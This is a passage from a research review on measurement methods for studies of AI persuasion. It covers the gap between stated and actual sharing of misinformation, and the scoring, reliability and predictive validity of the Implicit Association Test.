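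About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. They could no longer detect any effect of the original conversations. The AI's lead over the fundraisers had nearly disappeared, at 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p), but the charity still had the first donations. A temporary change of attitude may do little harm if nobody acts on it, but a fraudster can exploit a temporary willingness to pay by asking at the right moment. Researchers studying one-off actions therefore should not dismiss an effect just because it fades.

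### Whether people share what they say they would share

People in paid studies really do sign petitions and donate money, but they do so because researchers give them the opportunity. Many people share stories on social media anyway, and much misinformation spreads this way. Most studies measure sharing with a survey question such as "Would you consider sharing this story?"

Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared what people said they would share with actual sharing on Twitter. They took nearly 70 political headlines that 993 Americans had seen in surveys and counted how often Twitter users had shared each one. Headlines that more survey participants were willing to share tended to get more shares on Twitter, with a correlation of about 0.45. An increase of 17 to 20 percentage points in willingness was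 associated with about ten times as many shares.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to predict which headlines will spread. It doesn't show whether the people who said they would share a headline did, because the survey respondents and the Twitter users were different people. Mosleh and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that a treatment that changes survey answers will change real sharing.

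Individuals' stated intentions can differ widely from their behaviour. Unfried and Priebe (2024), in *Who shares fake news on social media?*, showed 5,307 Facebook users in six African countries a false article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility. When asked, 52.1 per cent said they would like to share it on Facebook, but 13.8 per cent clicked the share button when given the chance straight afterwards.

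The two studies are compatible. If people overstate their willingness to share by a similar amount for every headline, the survey will rank the headlines correctly but greatly exaggerate how much they will be shared. Similarly, if a chatbot in a study raises stated willingness to share from 52 to 60 per cent, but only about a quarter of willing people follow through, actual sharing rises by about 2 percentage points.

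Some of the gap in the vaccine study may come from its safeguards. The researchers added tedious steps before people could share the article, and the website hosting it carried a notice that it contained misinformation. These precautions were sensible, because observing the real spread of a false health claim means allowing some of it. But they also made sharing harder than usual, so more of the 52 per cent might have followed through without them.

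The choice of measure also affected which people seemed most likely to spread the article. Participants who did worse on three maths questions were more likely to say they would share it, but no more likely to click the button. A campaign that used the survey answers to decide whom to teach about misinformation might therefore have chosen the wrong people.

### Sharing without believing

Unfried and Priebe later asked participants whether the article was true. They classed 54.7 per cent as having recognised that it was misinformation, and reported that this group made up about 37 per cent of those who shared it. These figures can be used to work out how closely sharing followed belief.

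| | Thought the article was true | Did not think so |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants | 45% | 55% |
| Said they would share it | 69% | 38% |
| Clicked to share it | 19% | 9% |

People who believed the article were about twice as likely to share it as people who did not. But four in five believers did not share it, and more than a third of those who shared it did not judge it true. Knowing that a participant shared the article would raise the estimated chance that they believed it from 45 to 63 per cent, while knowing that they did not share it would lower the chance only to 42 per cent.

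The figure for sharing without belief is probably too high, because Unfried and Priebe counted anyone who chose the midpoint of the five-point truth scale as having recognised the misinformation. Some of those people may have been unsure, and others may have believed the article when they shared it but doubted it by the time they were asked.

People also have many reasons for not sharing something they believe. *I don't trust them* (2024) reports an experiment in which, in 73 per cent of cases, participants said they were extremely unlikely to share the headline they had seen. About a third of the explanations for not sharing mentioned a wish to avoid inaccurate content. But 24 per cent of participants rarely shared news, and 20 per cent were not interested in the topic. If an AI persuaded these people that a false headline was true, a record of their sharing would probably not reveal it.

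One explanation for sharing without belief is that people do not think about whether a story is true. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe a model in which the appeal of sharing a post depends on its qualities, how much the person cares about each quality, and which ones the person is thinking about. With three qualities, the appeal is:

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂P + a₃β₃H

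F is how false the post is, P is how well it suits the person's politics, and H is how funny it is. Each β is how much the person cares about the corresponding quality. Each a is 1 if the person has that quality in mind and 0 if not. People can keep only some of the qualities in mind at once.

Suppose a man cares most about accuracy, so that β₁ is 3 and the other two βs are 2, and that he can think about only two qualities at a time. He sees a post that is false, funny and on his side, so F, P and H are all 1. If he is thinking about politics and humour, U = 2 + 2 = 4, and he shares it. If he is thinking about accuracy and politics, U = −3 + 2 = −1, and he doesn't share it, even though his values are the same in both cases.

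If this account is right, reminding people about accuracy should change what they share. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 Americans in total, in which some people first did a task such as rating the accuracy of an unrelated headline. These tasks widened the gap between how often people would share true and false headlines by an average of 72 per cent, so a gap of 5 percentage points would become 8.6.

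Pennycook and Rand also describe an experiment on Twitter that measured real sharing rather than survey answers. The researchers sent a private message to users who had shared links from Breitbart and Infowars, two highly partisan American sites that have published misleading stories. The message asked for an opinion on one headline's accuracy, and the researchers chose at random when each user would get it. In the 24 hours afterwards, users shared news from more trustworthy sources. They did not know they were in an experiment, so they were not trying to please the researchers. The result is good evidence that inattention affects real sharing, at least for a day.

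Other people may share a story they know is false, to cause trouble or to show which side they are on. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* gives one such social motive in its title. A reminder about accuracy should have little effect on people who already know a story is false. Both explanations could be right about different people, and under either one, researchers can't treat a shared post as a statement of belief.

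*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* cites evidence that merely seeing misinformation can make people more likely to believe it later. Someone who shares a fake video as a joke, without believing it, may therefore still lead others to believe it.

### How the question changes the answer

Some of the apparent gap between belief and sharing comes from the wording of surveys. Researchers have often asked whether a claim is accurate "to the best of your knowledge", but whether people "would consider" sharing it. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, found that people distinguished true claims from false ones better in their answers about sharing when the sharing question also began "to the best of your knowledge". Changing the wording of the accuracy question did not have this effect.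 People may reasonably say they would consider sharing a story they have not thought much about.

*I Think This News Is Accurate* found that people shared less fake news and more real news when sharing also meant endorsing the story as accurate. A repost with no comment may mean "this is true", "this is funny" or "look what these people are saying now", and a share count includes all three.

Several studies find a closer connection between belief and willingness to share. In *Why do people spread false information online?*, belief that a false story was true was the strongest predictor of how likely people said they were to share it. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* reports that Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged that claim. In *Information battleground*, willingness to share false stories about Russia and Tanzania was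 lower on average than belief in them, but the two were nearly equal for stories about the European Union.

These results count against the idea that people share claims without any regard for truth. But asking people to judge whether a claim is true can change whether they say they would share it, because it makes accuracy harder to ignore. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* acknowledges this problem, since its participants judged each claim before saying whether they would share it. Mosleh and colleagues excluded some of their earlier data from the Twitter comparison for the same reason.

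A study of AI that measures both belief and sharing could ask about sharing first, but people might then adjust their stated beliefs to justify what they had agreed to share. Randomly assigning each person to only one of the two questions is safer. Researchers can then compare the AI's effects on belief and sharing without either question influencing answers to the other, but they can't see which believers would share.

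### Watching people in ordinary life

Field data record what people do outside a study, so they avoid the problem of asking questions. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). All had been corrected through Community Notes, a system in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. According to the notes, about 7 per cent of the posts contained AI-generated content. Those posts were less believable than other misleading posts but significantly more likely to go viral.

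This would be surprising if people shared only what they believed. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment, so many people may have shared them because they were amusing or striking. But the data cannot show what those people believed, because the believability ratings came from a language model that estimated how plausible each post would seem to a general audience. Human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with the model, but they were not the people who had shared the posts.

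The way the posts were selected also limits the comparison. The data included only posts with a note that other users had rated as helpful, and an obscure post may never get one. If users tend to notice AI-generated posts only once they are popular, but notice other kinds of posts even when they are less popular, AI-generated posts will look more viral than they are.

Field records can leave it unclear what a person did, as well as what they believed. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* counted how often Twitter users linked to websites that had published false stories. This method avoids having to check every article, but such websites publish true stories too, so a person could have a high count without ever having shared a false one.

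Linking people's survey answers to their social media accounts would help show both what they believed and what they shared. In *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, researchers planned to compare people's personalities and motives with the false stories they had actually posted on Twitter. So few people responded that the researchers realised early on they would not reach their target sample.

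## How the Implicit Association Test is run and scored, and how reliable it is

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) records how quickly people can sort words. They have less control over this speed than over what they tell a researcher or share online. For example, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, used a version that compares how readily people associate men and women with brilliance.

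### The seven blocks

Words appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing E or I. Some words stand for men ("he", "male") or women ("she", "female"). Others stand for brilliance ("genius", "brainiac") or friendliness ("outgoing", "chatty"). The test has seven blocks. The table shows a typical layout and the usual number of words in each block.

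| Block | Words | Press E for | Press I for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | 20 | Men | Women |
| 2 (practice) | 20 | Brilliant | Friendly |
| 3 (first pairing) | 20 | Men or brilliant | Women or friendly |
| 4 (first pairing) | 40 | Men or brilliant | Women or friendly |
| 5 (practice, keys reversed) | 20 | Women | Men |
| 6 (second pairing) | 20 | Women or brilliant | Men or friendly |
| 7 (second pairing) | 40 | Women or brilliant | Men or friendly |

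Someone who associates men with brilliance should respond faster in blocks 3 and 4, where "he" and "genius" need the same key, than in blocks 6 and 7, where they need different keys. Gender words and trait words strictly alternate in all four blocks, so people have to keep switching between the two kinds of sorting, which seems to make the difference in speed larger.

People tend to show a slightly stronger association for whichever pairing they do first, so researchers usually reverse the order for half the participants. They may also lengthen block 5 to give people more time to unlearn the old key assignments.

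If the participant presses the wrong key, the program usually signals the mistake and keeps timing until they press the right one, so errors add to the recorded time. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, advise discarding any response slower than 10 seconds. They also advise discarding all data from anyone who takes less than 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the words, because people that fast are just hitting keys. They would keep someone who is trying but gets nearly 40 per cent wrong.

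A poor choice of categories can make a test measure the wrong thing. If Sim and colleagues had contrasted "brilliant" with "stupid", participants could have sorted the words as good and bad, and the score might have shown which gender they liked better. The study avoided this problem by using "friendly", which is about as positive as "brilliant". However, a person could be quick at pairing men with "brilliant" and women with "friendly" mainly because they think of women as friendly. Sim and colleagues point out that the association between men and brilliance also appears when the contrasting trait is "funny", "creative" or "beautiful", so friendliness is unlikely to be the main cause.

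Unfamiliar categories are a particular problem in studies of chatbots, because people sort unfamiliar names slowly, which can make a new product look disliked. Researchers adding an IAT to Akbulut and colleagues' study of invented supplements would first have to teach participants both names until they could sort them easily. The control group would need the same training, or familiarity gained from the chatbot might be mistaken for liking. The words should also be simple. Greenwald and colleagues recommend avoiding negations such as "unhealthy", which people have to work out from "healthy", and using "sick" instead.

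### Turning reaction times into a D score

Suppose a woman takes 700 milliseconds per word on average when men and brilliance share a key, and 820 when women and brilliance do. The standard deviation of her response times across both pairings is 300 milliseconds. Her D score is the difference divided by that standard deviation:

D = (820 − 700) ÷ 300 = 0.40

Researchers do this calculation once for blocks 3 and 6 and once for blocks 4 and 7, then average the two results. In this example, both are 0.40. The standard deviation is calculated from the response times in both pairings together, so it grows as the gap between the pairings grows, and D cannot go above 2 or below −2. D differs from the standardised effect size d, which uses the spread between people instead of the spread of one person's response times.

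The test score is the difference between a person's average response times in the two pairing conditions, divided by that person's own standard deviation. The division stops slow people from getting extreme scores just because they are slow. For example, a woman who averages 700 and 820 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.40. A man who takes twice as long over everything, averaging 1,400 and 1,640 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 600, also scores 0.40. A score in plain milliseconds would make his association look twice as strong as hers.

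Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, chose this formula after comparing several on tests that volunteers had taken on a public website. They mainly wanted a score that correlated strongly with self-reported attitudes and weakly with how fast people responded overall. Seeking a strong correlation with self-reports makes sense if IAT response times and self-reports partly reflect the same associations. But it also means that the standard score was chosen partly because it agreed with self-reports, which is awkward for anyone who values the IAT for revealing what self-reports miss.

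Researchers can treat errors, slow responses and practice blocks in many other ways. In *Should We Stop Looking for a Better Scoring Algorithm*, Richetin, Costantini and colleagues (2015) combined such choices into 420 scoring methods. Researchers should name their method before seeing the data, because with so many available, one may well produce an effect by chance.

A D score of zero means the person was equally fast at both pairings. It doesn't mean she believes men and women are equally brilliant, or that she has no stereotypes. She might associate both genders strongly with brilliance, or neither.

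Psychologists also disagree over whether a score of zero means no preference. Greenwald and colleagues describe a 2015 paper in which Hart Blanton and others argued that the neutral point on race tests is about half a standard deviation above zero. This would greatly affect claims about how many people are biased. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023), volunteers' race scores averaged 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.42. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 80 per cent of people are above zero, but only 63 per cent are above the higher neutral point.

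The best evidence that a score of zero is neutral comes from Dario Cvencek and colleagues, who combined 36 studies with 9,808 participants. They used a theory of how a person's associations with themselves, with a group and with a trait should fit together. The theory predicts a pattern that should appear only if zero is neutral, and the data matched it almost exactly, with an estimated error of −0.005 on the D scale. The match is impressive, but it supports a neutral zero only if one accepts the theory.

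The dispute over where the neutral point lies mostly doesn't matter for a randomised study of a chatbot. If one group averages 0.30 and the control group averages 0.20, the difference is 0.10 wherever the neutral point is.

### How reliable the scores are

Besides test-retest reliability, researchers check an IAT's internal consistency, which is how well different parts of a single sitting agree. Greenwald and colleagues cite reviews of published studies in which internal consistency averages 0.80 (257 studies) and test-retest reliability averages 0.50 (58 studies).

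Roughly half of the variation in scores, then, comes from lasting differences between people. About 30 per cent comes from things that affect the whole of one sitting but not the next, such as mood or how the person approached the task. The remaining 20 per cent or so is random noise within a sitting.

Other estimates of test-retest reliability are mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. *Brand Discrimination* cites a 2007 review with a median of 0.56, while Axt and colleagues found 0.35 among volunteers who happened to take the same test twice.

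Explicit scales are usually much more stable than the IAT over short periods. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which race IAT scores taken two months apart correlated at 0.44, while self-reported racial preferences correlated at 0.88. In *A multi-faceted approach to the study of the relationship between self-esteem*, a standard self-esteem questionnaire reached 0.86 and a self-esteem IAT only 0.30.

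Self-report's advantage over the IAT in retest reliability can be much smaller over several years. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) discusses a study that followed more than 3,000 American medical students for six years. Their ratings of how warmly they felt towards racial groups correlated at 0.43 to 0.52 between occasions, and their IAT scores at 0.37 to 0.40. The IAT correlations were no lower over the whole period than over parts of it. They should have fallen with time if people's associations had been drifting steadily, so the pattern fits better with a stable trait that the test measures badly.

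### Individual verdicts and group averages

The control group in the first experiment by Sim and colleagues had an average D score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard error of measurement shows how far one person's score typically falls from the average they would get over many sittings:

0.34 × √(1 − 0.50) = 0.24

A 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or about 0.47 either way. The woman who scored 0.40 could therefore have a long-run average anywhere from −0.07 to 0.87, or from no association to a very strong one. If she took the test again, she would have about a 15 per cent chance of scoring below zero, which would suggest the opposite stereotype.

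Researchers who care only about her state at the time, for example just after she has used a chatbot, could use the internal consistency of 0.80 instead. This gives a margin of 0.30, which is still larger than the average score of 0.20.

Changes in one person's score are even less certain, because both sittings contain error. The margin of error for a change is 1.96 × 0.34 × √(2 × 0.50), or 0.67. A rise from 0.40 to 0.80 after someone talked to a chatbot would fall within that margin, so chance could explain it. A single IAT should not be used to tell a person that she is biased or that an AI has changed her.

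Repeating the test helps a lot. If one sitting has reliability r, the average of k sittings should have a reliability of

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the test-retest correlation is 0.50, the average of eight IATs should have a reliability of 0.89. Greenwald and colleagues report the same figure for people who took eight IATs over two years. They compare this to blood pressure, which doctors measure several times before diagnosing a problem. Averaging eight tests reduces the margin of error for an individual's score to about 0.17, but few people who have volunteered for a ten-minute conversation will want to take that many.

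Averages across people are much more precise than individual scores. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between averages is about 0.03, and with 170 in each it is 0.07. Averages also tend to be stable when the test is repeated. In *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes*, the average score on an age test was 0.34 the first time and 0.35 about a week later.

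A study using a measure with a reliability of 0.50 needs about twice as many participants to detect the same change in associations as a study using a perfectly reliable one. A large sample does not correct errors that shift everyone's scores in the same direction, such as slower responses caused by an unfamiliar product name.

Before-and-after designs can mislead because people's first IAT tends to give a more extreme score than later ones. A group that starts at 0.35 might drop to 0.30 with no treatment. A researcher without a control group could then conclude that the AI had reduced a stereotype when people had only got used to the task. Greenwald and colleagues recommend either adding a control group that is also tested twice or giving everyone a practice IAT first.

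### What the score reflects

Even if the score were perfectly reliable, it would still be unclear what it measures. The simplest interpretation is that it reflects a personal attitude or stereotype, which would mean that the woman who scored 0.40 thinks of men as brilliant, whether or not she admits it.

She may instead have merely learned what her culture says. Devine argued that people know stereotypes they reject, and the first experiment by Sim and colleagues fits this explanation. Men agreed more than women did with statements that men are more brilliant, but women's IAT scores were slightly higher (0.20 against 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance). If the scores mainly reflected personal agreement, men's should have been higher.

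Some psychologists have tried to remove the influence of cultural knowledge on scores by changing the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" to "I like" and "I don't like". Scores then agree more closely with self-reports. This could mean the new labels capture personal attitudes better, or that they turn the task into a self-report made under time pressure.

Schimmack argues that the IAT mostly measures the same attitudes as self-reports, only less accurately. On this view, the two correlate weakly because of errors in measurement, and there is no hidden attitude to find. The medical students' data show where this argument is strong and where it is incomplete. Their IAT scores and their ratings from different years correlated at about 0.18. To estimate how closely the lasting parts of the two measures agree, one can divide by the square root of the product of their test-retest correlations,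 which averaged about 0.39 and 0.47:

0.18 ÷ √(0.39 × 0.47) = 0.42

If only random error separated the two measures, this value should be close to 1. Something else in the IAT must therefore be lasting. Schimmack attributes it to the method, arguing that some people consistently get higher scores because of how they handle the task. A lasting implicit attitude that people do not report would produce the same value, so these data cannot show which explanation is correct.

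There is good evidence that skill plays some part in IAT scores. Santos, Do Bú and colleagues note in *Implicit association tests for all* (2026) that scores depend partly on how well a person can switch between mental tasks. McFarland and Crouch (2002) found that scores in milliseconds were related to general speed, and that scores on IATs about racism or self-esteem correlated with scores on IATs about unrelated subjects. When Cai, Sriram and colleagues rescored the data as D scores in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, the relationship with speed disappeared.

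Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, used statistical models to separate associations from the ability to give correct answers in 2,036 people who took a race IAT twice. The processes behind correct answers were fairly stable from one sitting to the next, while the associations were not. This suggests that some of the stable part of an IAT score has little to do with race. Random assignment should balance such skills between a chatbot group and a control group, but it can't correct for the effect of a long chat that leaves one group more tired.

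The situation may also affect scores. According to Santos and colleagues, scores change depending on whether people take the test in public or in private, and people can fake them when told to. Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argue that a score largely reflects how strongly a person's surroundings bring a stereotype to mind, which makes bias more a feature of places than of people. This view, which they call the "bias of crowds", would explain why individuals' scores vary so much while regional averages are stable, and why, as *Systemic racism* recounts, regional averages are more closely related to social outcomes than individual scores are.

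Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that ordinary noise would produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a fixed level of bias, and the true averages in two counties are 0.20 and 0.30. With 1,000 tests in each county, the second will average higher almost every time, even though many individuals' scores change considerably between sittings. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) disagreed in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, though they accept that scores could reflect both people and their surroundings.

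Noise alone can explain the basic pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence for the bias of crowds theory. The high reliability of eight averaged tests doesn't refute the theory, because most people's surroundings change little over two years. People who move house provide a better test. *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias in the United States* cites evidence that individuals' bias does not change significantly in the first few months after a move. That counts against a strong version of the theory, although a few months may be too short for bias to change, and movers often keep their old friends and favourite websites.

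The dispute affects how to interpret a shift in average scores in research on AI. If a chatbot spends ten minutes praising male physicists and scores then rise, people may have changed their minds, or the conversation may just have made a familiar stereotype come to mind more easily. A second test a few weeks later would help show whether the change lasted, but not whether anyone agreed with the stereotype.

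### Other timed and indirect tasks

Several other tasks try to measure the same kind of association. In evaluative priming, the older method that Fazio and others used, a picture appears briefly before each word. In the affect misattribution procedure, people see a picture and then an unfamiliar symbol, usually a Chinese character, and judge whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. They know they should ignore the picture, but their feelings about it tend to affect the judgement. This task doesn't depend on speed, but Santos and colleagues note that its reliability has sometimes been below 0.60.

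The single-category IAT drops one of the two groups that the ordinary IAT compares. It would suit the sleeping tablet example, because participants could sort words about the tablet with good words and then with bad ones, without a rival product. But a score of zero is harder to interpret. Axt and colleagues studied ten topics. In seven of them, the single-category scores were on average slightly favourable to the group that people usually stereotype, such as old people or fat people, while the ordinary IAT showed a preference for the other group.

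Axt and colleagues also used a task called sorting paired features, in which people sort a picture and a word together into one of four corners. The table shows how closely people's scores on each task matched their scores at a second sitting and their scores on the ordinary IAT.

| Task | Test-retest correlation | Correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.35 | |
| Single-category IAT | 0.39 | 0.26 |
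| Sorting paired features | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Evaluative priming | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Noise in these tasks keeps the correlations in the last column low. Correcting for it as before gives about 0.7 for the single-category test and 0.9 for sorting paired features. These higher values make it less likely that the lasting part of an IAT score is only skill at the IAT, although a general skill at fast sorting could still explain some of it. Priming is too unreliable for the correction to mean much. It also had no correlation with the single-category test, so researchers can't assume that these tasks are interchangeable.

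### Why an association is not a belief

All these tasks measure how strongly two ideas are associated but not how they are related, and better reliability would not remove this limit. Someone who often hears that the tablet cures insomnia could end up with the same score as someone who often hears that it causes insomnia.

Axt and colleagues accept that what people know to be true can still influence their performance on these tasks. A man who learns that the tablet is poisonous will probably become quicker to sort it with bad words. But a researcher can't infer what he believes from the faster sorting alone, because a rumour he rejected or an ugly packet might have had the same effect.

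Some tasks get around this by using whole statements. In the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure (IRAP), people see two items and must quickly say how they are related. In one block they have to answer as if, for example, the tablet were safe, and in the next as if it were dangerous. If they are faster in the first block, the researcher infers that "safe" fits their beliefs better. The task can distinguish between opposite claims about the same two ideas, but its scores are also unreliable, like those of many tasks based on reaction times.

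The autobiographical IAT, which Giuseppe Sartori and colleagues introduced in 2008, keeps the seven blocks but replaces the words with sentences. Some are plainly true or false for anyone taking the test, such as "I am sitting at a computer" and "I am climbing a mountain". Others describe two versions of an event, only one of which happened to the participant. Participants should respond faster when the real version shares a key with the true sentences. To test whether a chatbot had convinced someone of a false claim, a researcher could replace the two versions of the event with the claim and its opposite.

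The method is not fully secure, because people can learn to speed up on the harder pairing and reverse their result. Greenwald and colleagues think that using sentences as test items has worked so far, but that it is unclear how widely this can be done. Participants have to recognise each sentence almost instantly, which limits the test to short and simple claims. For example, a chatbot's most misleading claim might be that a tablet is safe for people who take it less than twice a week, which few people could sort in under a second.

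## Whether implicit scores predict behaviour

A timed test could be worth adding to a study of chatbots even if nobody is sure what it measures. Suppose two groups of people rate a sleeping tablet as equally safe, but one group is quicker to pair its name with "poison" and later buys fewer tablets. The test would have detected a difference that the ratings missed. Psychologists have looked for such evidence mainly in research on prejudice, by comparing people's IAT scores with how they treat members of a particular group.

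### How strong the link is

In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports on subjects ranging from racial discrimination to shopping and close relationships. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) included only studies of race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered any social group, including women, old people and people with a mental illness. The last row of the table comes from Axt and colleagues (2023), who tested volunteers instead of reviewing earlier studies.

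| Year | Evidence | What counted as behaviour | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 184 samples, 14,900 people | Actions, judgements and bodily responses | 0.27 |
| 2013 | 5,433 people | Six kinds of outcome, from conduct towards another person to policy preferences and brain activity | 0.14 |
| 2018 | 217 reports, 36,071 people | Eighteen kinds, including seating distance, voting, academic performance and brain activity | 0.10 |
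| 2023 | 250 outcomes, typically about 1,300 people for each | Answers to questions about beliefs, policies, and past or expected behaviour | 0.08 |

If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.27 means that someone in the top half of IAT scores has about a 59 per cent chance of being in the top half for the behaviour. With a correlation of 0.10 the chance is 53 per cent, and with no correlation it is 50 per cent.

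The falling averages don't mean that the test got worse, because the analyses covered different kinds of studies. The 2009 analysis included subjects such as politics, where people's associations, opinions and actions tend to agree. Self-reports also predicted behaviour well in that analysis, with an average correlation of 0.36, although they did worse on sensitive subjects. Kurdi and colleagues deliberately used lenient inclusion criteria, and even kept a study that related racial attitudes to smoking. Oswald and colleagues concluded that the IAT was poor at predicting who would discriminate against whom, and no better than self-reports.

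Much of what these analyses count as behaviour, including brain activity and self-reported opinions about policy, is not what most people would call behaviour. The outcomes most like the purchases and donations in AI research are sharing out resources and helping others. Kurdi and colleagues found no detectable link between IAT scores and either, and the average correlation for sharing out resources was −0.05. But three of the four kinds of outcome without a detectable link had fewer than ten studies each, so the true correlations could be somewhat higher.

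The correlation also varies widely around the average of 0.10. Kurdi and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study would probably fall between −0.14 and 0.32. Most studies were too small to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, which requires about 780 people. The median sample was 40.

Better methods may raise the correlation between implicit scores and behaviour. It averaged 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.54) in 13 studies that met five conditions. These studies set out to test the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT or the IRAP, used attributes that were true opposites, compared people's treatment of two groups, and chose a behaviour that closely matched the test. The conditions are sensible, but Kurdi and colleagues combined them after finding which features went with higher correlations, so some of the increase may be due to chance.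 They also point out that researchers may describe the link with behaviour as their main interest only after finding one.

In the 2023 study, the single-category IAT predicted outcomes slightly better than the ordinary IAT, with an average correlation of 0.098 against 0.079. It improved on predictions from self-reported attitudes for 159 of the 250 outcomes, compared with 87 for the ordinary IAT. Some of these improvements were tiny, and were detectable only because each test had over a thousand people. The ordinary IAT's average correlation also varied greatly by subject. It was 0.21 for attitudes to gay people and 0.01 for stereotypes about gender and science.

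Axt and colleagues think the single-category test predicted behaviour better because most of the outcomes concerned only the group that people usually stereotype. Kurdi and colleagues found that the ordinary IAT predicted behaviour better when the measure of behaviour also compared two groups. The test should therefore match the behaviour, so an ordinary IAT would suit a choice between two supplements better than a decision about whether to buy a particular sleeping tablet.

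### Correcting for noise

Random error weakens any correlation, so the link between people's associations and their behaviour may be stronger than these averages suggest. The usual correction starts from this formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose the IAT has a reliability of 0.5, the usual test-retest figure, and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.10 then implies a true one of

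0.10 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.17

The reliability of 0.7 for behaviour is a guess, because researchers rarely check whether people would behave the same way on another day. If someone's choice of seat on one afternoon has a reliability of only 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.26. If the figure for behaviour stays at 0.7 but the IAT's internal consistency of 0.8 replaces its test-retest reliability, the corrected correlation is 0.13.

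The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. That assumption fails if the "behaviour" is another reaction-time task, as it was in some of the studies that Oswald and colleagues pooled. A general skill at fast sorting could affect both scores and create a correlation unrelated to prejudice. The correction would then enlarge this false correlation.

Correcting a correlation for measurement error also magnifies the effect of chance. Schimmack discusses a study of twelve people in which race IAT scores correlated at 0.58 with a difference in brain activity. He estimates that only 20 per cent of the variation in race IAT scores reflects what the test is meant to measure, which would make the true correlation 0.58 ÷ √0.20, or 1.30. Correlations can't exceed 1, so either the 0.58 was largely chance or the 20 per cent is too low. Chance is more likely, because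 the study had only twelve people.

A sound correction for measurement error estimates how closely associations and behaviour would agree if researchers could measure both perfectly. It does not improve predictions from real scores, which are still noisy and correlate with behaviour at 0.10.

### Whether the test adds anything to asking

A measure can predict behaviour without improving on the prediction a simpler measure already gives. For example, someone's height in inches predicts their weight, but it adds nothing if their height in centimetres is already known.

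Kurdi and colleagues tried to separate how much implicit measures and self-reports each contribute to predicting behaviour. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates the relations between underlying traits while allowing for measurement error. They estimated that, among people with the same self-reported attitude, those one standard deviation higher on an error-free IAT would be 0.14 standard deviations higher on the behaviour. The equivalent figure for self-reports was 0.11. Kurdi and colleagues call the result tentative because only 20 per cent of the studies had reported the reliability of their implicit measure, and they had to fill in plausible values for the rest.

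Schimmack replies that 0.14 is very small. Squaring it gives 0.02, so a perfect IAT would account for about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour beyond what self-reports explain, and a real one for less. He also argues that the analysis removed random error but not systematic error, such as a consistent tendency to soften one's answers. If people do this, the IAT may measure some of the attitude they left out of their self-reports. It would then improve the prediction without revealing a separate, hidden attitude.

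This objection is strong against the idea of hidden attitudes but weaker against using the test, because a second imperfect measure of the same thing can still be useful. A fair comparison would be between the test and a few extra self-report questions, which take less time than seven blocks of sorting.

Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan disputed Schimmack's statistical model of their own data and proposed another. The table gives the two models' estimates of how strongly each kind of measure predicts three outcomes when the other kind is held constant.

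| Outcome and predictor | Vianello and Bar-Anan's model | Schimmack's model |
|---|---|---|
| Interracial contact: self-reports | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Interracial contact: implicit tests | −0.12 | 0.09 (could be chance) |
| Intended vote: self-reports | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Intended vote: implicit tests | 0.16 (could be chance) | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Past vote: self-reports | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.71 |
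| Past vote: implicit tests | 0.66 | 0.11 (could be chance) |

Schimmack answers that his model is simpler and fits the data better. He also finds it odd that implicit tests add so much to the prediction of voting when implicit and self-reported political attitudes correlate at 0.9 in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model. A correlation that high makes it very hard to separate the effects of the two. In an ordinary regression, it would make the standard errors about 2.3 times as large as with unrelated predictors. Vianello and Bar-Anan's results also look unstable, since self-reports account for most of the prediction of intended votes but implicit tests account for most of the prediction of past votes, for no obvious reason. Their result for interracial contact is more plausible, but it disappears in Schimmack's model. These data probably can't settle the question.

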